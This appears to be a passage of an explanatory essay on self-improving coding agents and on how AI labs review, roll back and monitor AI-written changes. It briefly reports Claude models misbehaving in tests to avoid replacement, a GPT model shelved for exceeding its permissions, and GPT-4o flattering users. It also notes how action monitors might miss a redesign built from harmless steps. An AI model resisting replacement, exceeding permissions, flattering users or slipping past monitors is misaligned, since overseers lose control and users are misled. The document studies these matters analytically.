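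### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The original Gödel machine needed a proof before each change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, relied on test results instead. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on a frozen language model and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files, creates them or overwrites them in full. Each of the 80 iterations in the main experiment then goes as follows:

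1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. A second model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest children face another 140.
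5. Any child that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score.

The chance of picking a given parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favors high scores and the second favors versions that the system has not yet explored much. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it. No version ever drops out for scoring badly.

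The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored about the same (14.2%), but the best agent scored only 30.7%, presumably because the search had favored versions that scored well on those 50 tasks by chance or were suited to them.

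SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be a poor measure. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark as flawed in September. The bad tests distort comparisons between versions of one agent less than they distort absolute scores, because every version faces the same tests, but they can still make a useful change appear to have no benefit.

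### What the choice of parent changes

To find out which features of the system mattered, the researchers ran three variants. The table gives the best score from each.

| Variant | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

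The variant that built on its latest version gained three points on one benchmark and none on the other. This variant replaces each parent with its child as long as the child can still edit code, even if the child scores worse. A harmful change therefore stays until a later version happens to repair it, and the agent that has to repair it is weaker because of it.

Building on the best version avoids this and keeps most of the improvement. The researchers modeled this variant on an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the earlier system went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 iterations. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a similar but stricter system, AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Keeping improvements and discarding the rest can evidently produce substantial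 gains. The archive adds about ten points in one experiment and eight in the other.

Those margins are uncertain. A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone, so a ten-point gap between two scores is roughly two standard errors of the difference. On Polyglot, the eight-point gap amounts to four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that its result was not due to chance, but the repeats did not cover the variants or SWE-bench. The researchers estimate that the full system's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the variant with a fixed modifier and the variant with no archive.

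The variant in which the starting agent makes every change tests instead whether an agent gets better at changing itself. This variant improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Of the agents it produced, 32.5% could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system, so the improved agents seem to have broken their successors less often.

### One successful lineage

Six changes separate the starting agent from the best one on SWE-bench. The researchers published the code for each.

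| Change | New part | Effect on older code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A check that rejects empty solutions and ones that only alter tests, with up to three attempts | Puts a loop around what had been a single attempt |
| 2 | Viewing a chosen range of lines | Keeps viewing the whole file as the default |
| 3 | Replacing one exact piece of text | Deletes the command for overwriting a whole file |
| 4 | Summarizing older messages when a conversation gets too long | Replaces code that only reported the error |
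| 5 | Producing up to three valid solutions and choosing one | Calls old functions that the main routine had never used |
| 6 | Showing earlier attempts to later ones | Restricts the function that chose between solutions to breaking ties |

The third change is the clearest replacement. To alter one line with the old command, the agent had to overwrite the whole file and reproduce every other line correctly. The new command avoids this by swapping one piece of text for another. Deleting the old command was also safe, because the agent could still overwrite files with its other tool. Little else depended on the old command, so it was hardly entrenched.

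The fifth change resembles the tinkering that Jacob described. The starting agent's files already contained human-written functions for running a project's existing tests and for choosing between competing solutions, but its main routine called the model once and stopped. Several versions later, the agent built its new selection procedure from these unused functions. A system that deleted unused code would have had to reinvent them.

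Two versions in the lineage, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The archive kept both, and their descendants eventually beat every earlier agent. A rule that accepts only improvements would have deleted them, although the agent might have proposed the same changes again later. The lower scores may also have been due to chance, because an agent that can solve 40% of tasks will often score six percentage points above or below that on a set of 60.

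### Old versions and old parts

An archive preserves whole versions, but their code may not survive in later agents. If 51.3% of 80 children could edit code, about 41 entered the archive. Only six of them are on the best agent's line of descent, so the other 35 contributed none of its code. The variant with no archive could have kept every original function through 80 iterations while storing only one version.

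The archive therefore helps the search replace parts as much as keep them. An agent can abandon a working design and try a worse one for a while, because the archive still holds the earlier design if the attempt fails. For the same reason, storing all of a system's ancestors is not evidence that its current version resembles them.

The best agent kept most of what it started with, partly because the instructions encouraged that. The prompt had the diagnosing model suggest a feature or tool to add or improve, but never one to remove. It also described the layout of the starting agent's files and the two functions that every tool must have. This description stayed the same throughout the run, so it would no longer have matched a child that reorganized itself completely.

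Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the new parts still helped after a change of model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot using o3-mini gained much less from its changes. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6%. The researchers take all four comparisons as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the last two differences come to about three tasks each out of 225. A scaffold that made one model much better may do almost nothing for the next, and a developer who upgrades the model would then have little reason to keep it.

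### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents partly by their own scores, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that agents with higher scores are often not better at improving themselves. It instead judges each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

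*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes and then extends a method for picking agents based on the results of their clades. A clade is an agent and all its descendants. The system counts the tasks each clade has solved and failed. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near its clade's success rate, and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider for clades with few results, so their agents still have a chance of being picked.

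In a hypothetical example, agent A has solved 12 of its 20 tasks (60%) and its descendants have solved 30 of 80, while agent B has solved 9 of 20 (45%) and its descendants have solved 51 of 80. A has the better individual score, but its clade (A and its descendants) has solved 42 of 100 tasks and B's has solved 60, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine will nearly always build on B. It can keep using a mediocre version for a long time because that version's descendants did well, which natural selection cannot do.

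The system beat earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot with less processor time. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the system scored 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and ran 2.38 to 6.86 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The survey also reports a correlation of 0.778 between the system's estimates and the measured performance of the clades.

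Judging versions by their descendants also introduces path dependence. The system judges a version with no children only by its own results. If its first child fails, the parent's record worsens and the system becomes less likely to give it a second. Two equally promising versions could therefore develop very differently because of one bad change, although the random draw leaves some chance of recovery.

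### Editing the procedure that makes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that diagnoses failures and proposes improvements, and the agent cannot change it. Hyperagents, the system that reused its old meta agent for mathematics grading, lets the agent edit this procedure and keeps the archive of earlier agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that Hyperagents outperformed versions without self-improvement or without the archive, as well as earlier self-improving systems. They also found that improvements to the procedure accumulated across runs.

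Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a step that forecasts the result of a change before the system tests it. A program asks a frozen language model how the proposed change will affect each task. If the predicted total is below the parent's score, the meta agent can revise its proposal once. The system then tests and stores the child, even if the forecast is still poor.

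In five runs of 40 generations each on Polyglot, the best version so far solved a median of 30.6% of tasks with forecasting, averaged over the whole run, compared with 21.0% for Hyperagents. The starting agent solved 16.27% of 166 tasks outside the search. The agents selected with forecasting improved on that by a median of 13.25 percentage points, and those from Hyperagents by 5.42. Forecasting also takes computing, though, and when Xie and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of tokens, the relative advantage on the first measure shrank from 46% to 10.9%. On paper review, the advantage on the same measure was 5.9% with the original 40 generations.

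The acceptance rule for forecasters is stricter than the one for agents. Every few generations the meta agent writes a new forecaster, while the old one stays in use. The system collects the next few results and checks how well each forecaster would have predicted them. The new one replaces the old one only if its forecasts for individual tasks are more accurate and its forecasts of the total score, after allowing for any consistent bias, are no worse. Because both are tested on the same new results, a lucky past score cannot keep an old forecaster in use. The newer forecaster predicted individual tasks better in 19 of 28 such comparisons.

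A forecaster that had evolved on paper review and robotics was carried over to a new run on mathematics grading, where the task and meta agents started from scratch. It helped those agents improve more than a fresh forecaster did. One component of a self-improving system can therefore be reused when the rest is restarted, if its job is general enough.

### Borrowing from another lineage

In an archive that only branches, a useful tool invented in one lineage never reaches the others unless they invent it too. The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 lets agents learn from other lineages. It keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents, and an agent can still change itself after studying one of its failures. The agent can now also change itself after comparing its attempts at two different tasks. If it failed a task, it can also study how an agent from another lineage approached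 that task.

In the third method, an agent reads the record of another agent's attempt, works out what that agent did differently, and writes its own version of the behavior into its own program. The system never copies source files between agents, so the method does not mix code from two parents, despite the reference to Mendel. The child belongs to the lineage of the agent that made the change.

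With the frozen model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements over their baselines on Polyglot and SWE-bench. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists 78.3% for this system on the 60 SWE-bench tasks where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, but the two used different models, so much of that gap may come from the models rather than the search.

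Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. An agent has *L* features, of which *d* are wrong, and each task requires *k* of them to be right. The chance of solving a task is

((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*.

If an agent has 50 features, ten of them wrong, and a task needs five, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. Correcting five of the ten raises it to 59%. From a single failure, the agent can infer only that at least one of the five features is wrong. If it fails two tasks for the same reason and they share only two features, it has two features to check instead of five and will more often correct the one that is wrong.

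The proof assumes that such comparisons are sound, and the simulation takes the size of their benefit as an input, so neither shows how much real agents gain. The model also treats each feature as right or wrong regardless of the others, which makes borrowing easy because a feature that helps one lineage will help any lineage that lacks it. In the experiments on citrate and on the glucocorticoid receptor, however, the effect of a change depended heavily on earlier changes. A borrowed procedure may also depend on tools or file formats that the borrower does not have. Asking each agent to write its own version is a sensible precaution against this, though it loses the bug fixes that an exact copy would include.

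### Ten generations of tools

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives the most detailed history of individual parts. Two lineages, both starting from an agent based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's, ran side by side for ten generations. One had instructions to expand its capabilities, and the other to adapt better when a plan failed. Each new version, whatever its quality, made the next change. No benchmark results guided the process. Instead, both agents could read the records of both lineages' previous round of changes, including the reasoning, edits and errors.

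The table shows what happened to five tools in the search that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column gives the average share of 269 benchmark tasks on which the two final agents used each tool.

| Tool | First appearance | Appearance in the other lineage | Use on benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-text replacement | Generation 1, capability | Generation 2 | 78% |
| Line-range viewing | Generation 2, capability | Generation 3 | 40% |
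| Character-range viewing | Generation 4, capability | Generation 5 | 0.2% |
| Text search with output limits | Generation 6, capability | Generation 7 | 9% |
| Reader for records of earlier changes | Generation 6, adaptive | Generation 7 | 0% |

Two sets of general instructions also appeared first in the adaptive lineage and soon afterwards in the other. By generation 7 both lineages had all seven additions, acquired in different orders. Because each could read about the other's work, this shows that communication between lineages can remove many of the differences that history would otherwise leave, but not that separate systems would converge.

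No benchmark task required the reader, but the agents kept it and worked on it for four generations because they needed it to study each other's records. The adaptive agent used it to examine the capability lineage's record before copying the search tool and its tests. After copying the reader, the capability agent noticed that many short excerpts could still add up to an overlong response, so it added an overall limit in generation 8. Later versions added filters and linked each result to the tool call that produced it. Selection based only on benchmark scores would not have favored keeping any of this. Usefulness outside the benchmark does not explain why the agents kept character-range viewing, which the final agents used on one benchmark task in total. It may have survived only because nothing prompted the agents to remove it.

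In the search that used DeepSeek's models, one lineage adopted a repair from another. In generation 5, the adaptive agent shortened its search results by keeping only the beginning and end of long lines, which could hide the text it had searched for. The capability agent read the record and, in generation 6, wrote a version that centered each excerpt on the match. In generation 7, the adaptive agent reproduced the fault, adopted the repair, and checked that the matching text stayed visible. Later generations made sure that edits preserved tabs and line endings. The tool's function stayed the same throughout these changes to its code.

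In both searches, these agents first added line-range viewing and exact-text replacement. The Darwin Gödel Machine had made the same two changes in its best lineage, with a different model and a different rule for choosing parents. Perhaps any agent that has to work with whole files will soon find something better. Alternatively, the solution may already have been in the models' training data. Yang and colleagues point out that the tools resemble designs that people had published and shown to work in 2024.

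### When building on the latest version works

SelfSearch always builds on its latest version, a practice that did badly in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Yet of the 12 results for its final agents (two lineages, two model families and three benchmarks), ten were better than the starting agent's, one was the same, and one was worse. The largest gain, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.1, was from 43.8% to 55.1%.

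Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that did use benchmark results, on ten development tasks. One search always revised its latest version, and the other chose versions to revise from an archive. Each search made ten revisions, and the researchers kept the version with the best development score.

| Models and benchmark | Starting agent | Latest version | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, SWE-bench Verified | 76.4% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
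| GPT, SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Verified | 81.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% |

The archive did better in one of the four comparisons, by five tasks out of 110, and worse in the other three, by one or two tasks each. So these results do not show that either approach is better, but they make it doubtful that the 27-point gap in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment is typical.

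The models probably explain much of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often produced successors that could no longer edit code, and an agent that damages itself so often needs earlier versions to return to. A 2026 model makes fewer such mistakes and can check its own edits before it finishes. Errors also have less time to accumulate over ten revisions than over 80. If this is right, stored versions matter less as agents become more reliable, although the risk of even one irreversible mistake would still justify keeping some.

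Improving the agent that makes the changes also seems to matter less than it used to. When the starting agent made every change in SelfSearch, the average score on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 points lower with GPT and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek. The same restriction lowered the score by 11 points in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Removing the records of earlier changes from SelfSearch lowered the scores by 2.1 and 2.9 points. Stronger models may already have more of the skill needed to modify an agent in their weights, so improving the scaffold adds less. But the SelfSearch differences amount to two to four tasks out of 120, and they come from a single search for each family of models.

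Spending on testing has changed even more. The SelfSearch search ran no benchmarks, so producing both lineages cost only $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing 41 agents would account for at least $14,000 of their $22,000. Checking was the main expense of replacing a part in 2025, as would be expected from the replacement test. SelfSearch leaves checking until the end, so nothing in the search revealed that its DeepSeek capability agent had become worse at SWE-bench Multilingual.

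### What the frozen parts hide

None of these agents changed its weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wrote that their framework could in principle let an agent rewrite its own training program, but they left this out because training a model takes so much computing power. The agents were also not allowed to change some parts of the system outside the weights, so those parts stayed in every generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its archive or its formula for choosing parents. In SelfSearch, the loop that passes messages between the model and its tools is in a separate program that the agent can call but not alter.

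The histories show which of the parts that agents could edit survived, but rarely why. Researchers could disable a final agent's tools one at a time, as Lenski and colleagues did with a digital organism's instructions, to learn which ones it relies on and which merely remain. They could also offer the agent a tested alternative to an old part and see whether it switches.

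## How developers' practices limit what a system can change

In the experiments with coding agents, researchers put the outer loop where the agents could not edit it. Agents at an AI company can propose changes to much of the code that trains and runs the next model, but their proposals go through a process that software engineers developed for human colleagues. That process affects which old parts remain, although nobody designed it to do so.

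### One change from proposal to release

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with thirty tools that read its text-file notes, is used at a company and starts moving the notes to a database. It first makes a branch, a separate copy of the code in the version control system, which records every saved state of the program and who changed it. Once the branch passes automated tests, the agent asks colleagues to accept the change by opening a pull request, which lists every changed line. A reviewer may ask for corrections before approving it. The agent then merges the branch into the main version.

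The company then releases the new version in stages. It might start with 1% of users, watch for errors, and raise the share over several days. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back to the previous version.

This routine favors small changes. A reviewer can follow 50 changed lines much better than 5,000, and small changes make faults easier to find. If a program worked a thousand changes ago and fails today, engineers can find the change that caused the fault in about ten tests, by testing the version halfway between and repeatedly halving the remaining range. If the same work had arrived as a single rewrite, they would have to search the whole rewrite for the fault.

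Staged release catches common faults much sooner than rare ones. If users start a million sessions a day, the 1% stage covers 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one session in 1,000 will show up about ten times on the first day, while one that affects one session in a million has only a 1% chance of showing up that day. This routine is therefore most likely to lose the obscure bug fixes that Spolsky described.

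These practices still allow a large redesign. The agent could put an adapter between the tools and the text files, then have the adapter write each note to both the files and the database. Once the two had matched for long enough, it could switch the tools to reading from the database and delete the files. Each change is small and testable, but together they completely replace the old storage. The temporary code takes extra work, which is why Sumner chose to port Bun all at once. Version control can also record a change of a million lines.

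Rollback becomes harder with time, though. While the adapter writes to both the text files and the database, the company can return to the files without losing anything. A week after the company deletes the files, version control still has the old code, but the newest notes exist only in the database, and someone would have to convert them back.

Developers can also store, test, release and roll back a model's weights. Reviewers cannot read changed weights the way they read changed code, so they have to judge the training data, the settings and the test results.

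### How much of the work AI now does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and automatic tools wrote some of the other lines, so people probably typed less than 20%. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experiments. These figures don't measure who decided what the code should do.

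Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written about 90% of its own code. This is self-modification in everyday commercial use, but Anthropic decides what to release.

An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they can merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This result is hard to judge because Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. Having one model check another of the same family is also risky. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Artifact Creation* that AI judges may add little independent evidence if they share the blind spots of the system whose work they check.

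Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index for research in September 2026, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction, and at least 90% of work was at that level or above. No area of work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

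Anthropic reported these figures about itself. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. But readers cannot check how METR weighed it.

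### What happens to review when output doubles

The best figures on human review come from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

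The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise was a company-wide trend. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed about a 1.5-fold increase to AI use, though developers chose when to adopt it.

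Review changed more than output did.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. By a rough calculation, about nine times as many pull requests a month went through without any human review. The number that received a written comment from a person still rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, which increased by a factor of 1.5. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout. Careful human review seems to have grown only as fast as the company added reviewers.

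Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, because their measures miss many defects, as well as problems that take years to appear. The company was also unusually favorable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

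AI also weakened the habit of making small changes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. After the mandate, the median was 66 lines for pull requests with the company's AI label and 41 for the rest. With size, author and month held constant, AI-labelled pull requests still took about 20% longer to merge after a person first reviewed them. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, and suggests that they may have been narrower in scope. If so, review delayed larger changes more than small ones, as one would expect from the routine.

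A pull request can merge quickly because nobody reviewed it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

In the study of the doubling mandate, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But if AI makes new code much quicker to write and old code only slightly quicker to change, developers have a reason to build new parts around the old ones rather than change the old ones.

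### Approving what nobody understands

Someone can approve a change without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the work, but not to understand it. They quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have to ask one copy of the company's model to read another's output. He thought people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

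One proposed remedy is an oral examination. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. Those people could use AI to find and display information but not to answer. Together, they would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could. After repeated failures, it would have to roll back earlier releases.

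Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a share *f* of all the work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous change that nobody understood.

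A company that adopted such audits would favor designs that people can explain, and would find it harder to keep old parts by default. When an expert leaves, colleagues who keep extending the expert's work would have to show that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months for this in important systems. Without such a rule, code that nobody understands may last a long time because people are afraid to change it. The audits would not cover what happens inside the weights, since the proposal does not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behavior. They also would not show whether a well-understood change is a good one.

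### Three decisions about models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the day after that it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

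According to OpenAI's later account, the update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have caused the flattery. With ordinary code, engineers could have removed one change and kept the others. But training had combined all the changes in the same weights, so OpenAI restored the entire earlier model and lost whatever the update had improved. It returned to that model because it was available and its faults were familiar.

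OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days because users complained. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and that models might have interests of their own. It also cited safety tests in which Claude models facing replacement had sometimes misbehaved to avoid it. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it and record any preferences about later models, without promising to act on them.

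Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model in service. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing it costs $40 a month, while training a replacement could cost many millions. A public service needs processors available for every model it offers, so a retired model is seldom worth running. Its successors need not contain any of its weights, so the commitment to keep weights preserves old versions without slowing the replacement of designs. The stored weights are useless unless someone also keeps the software that can run them.

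According to Reuters, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the network after the long first phase of training on text and other data, but before the shorter training that shapes how it behaves.

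The reported plan therefore keeps the model's knowledge, which takes the most computing to rebuild, and replaces the behavior added by later training. This makes sense if later training caused the model's tendency to exceed its permissions, but if the tendency came partly from the base model, the next version could inherit it. Retraining the base model would be expensive, so OpenAI has a strong reason to try the cheaper repair first, which is a mild form of path dependence.

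### Making self-modification reversible

Version control records the results of an agent's work but usually not the steps that led to them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records every step, including each rule change, tool call and model response, in a log that it only adds to. The system computes the agent's current state by replaying the log from the beginning. Because the log includes changes the agent makes to its own rules, a user can reconstruct the agent as it was just before any such change.

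Language models can answer the same question differently each time, which would normally make it impossible to repeat a run exactly. ActiveGraph stores each response with a fingerprint of the request that produced it. During a replay, it looks up the stored response instead of calling the model again. In a strict replay, it also compares the new run with the record entry by entry and stops at the first difference.

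A user can also fork a run by copying the log up to some point and continuing differently from there. Suppose an agent considers ten possible changes to itself at step 150 of a 200-step run. Repeating the full run for each change would take 2,000 steps. With forks, each change needs only the last 51 steps, for a total of 510, and the user can then compare the results. Forks resemble the archives in the experiments with coding agents, but a fork can start in the middle of a task as well as from a finished version.

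Nakajima demonstrated the system by having it research three fictional companies for an investor, using recorded responses, which produced a log of 671 entries. He did not build or test a self-improving agent. Very long logs would become slow to replay, because the system cannot yet shorten them. A fork also needs a working model once it passes the copied part of the log. If the provider has retired the original model, the replay will still be exact, but anything after the fork will come from a different model, so the comparison will mix the effect of switching models with the effect of the change being tested. Stored weights would help if the user could get access to them.

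A system could store each change it keeps as a separate patch, so that it can later remove one without losing the others. Program code already allows this. A LoRA correction can serve as a patch to a model's weights because it leaves the original weights unchanged. If OpenAI had been able to keep its changes to GPT-4o separate, it might have removed only the ones that made the model flatter users.

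Separate patches make a change easier to remove, but patches depend on one another, so the system still has to find out what relied on the change. A system that has added 20 patches one at a time has run 21 versions, counting the original, out of more than a million possible combinations. Removing the newest patch restores a version it has already tested, but removing any other creates a combination that has never run. Wang and colleagues recommend rechecking the parts a change affects, because earlier test results can go out of date.

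In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Railway and nuclear engineers have written them for decades. Tests on a finished model can prevent its release, but by then the weights exist, and an agent may already have done damage during training. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would need a safety case before the next stretch of training, and without one the existing version would stay unchanged.

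The Gödel machine has a similar rule, but it requires a proof, while a safety case gives people evidence to judge. Requiring safety cases would probably favor gradual changes, because a developer who trains a slightly larger version of a familiar design can reuse most of the previous argument, while one who adopts a new architecture may have to start again. It is also unclear how convincing the arguments would be. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers have outlined a safety case, based on outside controls, for using powerful models that might be misaligned, but that nobody has yet demonstrated one.

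### What a rollback cannot undo

Nakajima acknowledges that his log cannot reverse anything an agent has done outside the program. If the agent has sent a customer an email, a replay will show the email without sending it again, but the customer has still read it. The same is true of a payment, a leaked password or a file deleted from someone else's computer.

A withdrawn model can also leave traces in later ones. Text it wrote may end up in their training data, and other programs may already rely on its behavior. Bodkin and colleagues add that mistakes in research code can carry over into a trained model's weights. The developer might never notice these mistakes and would have to retrain the model to remove them.

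Actions with lasting effects need to be checked beforehand. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and Raj reports that an automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month with over a billion decisions. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. These figures don't measure how much the monitors miss. The monitors might not catch a redesign made up of individually harmless actions.

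### Competition and the time spent on checking

As AI gets faster at writing code, skipping review saves a larger share of the total time. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, a company that skips the review finishes in eight hours instead of ten, which is 1.25 times as fast. If AI cuts the writing to 0.8 hours, the company finishes in 0.8 hours instead of 2.8, which is 3.5 times as fast. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck in its own work.

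Competitive pressure can lead developers either to replace an old design or to keep it. A company in a hurry may merge a large rewrite that careful reviewers would have sent back. It may also keep a flawed base model, or patch an awkward program again, because starting over would let a rival get ahead.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company leads. Competition also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.
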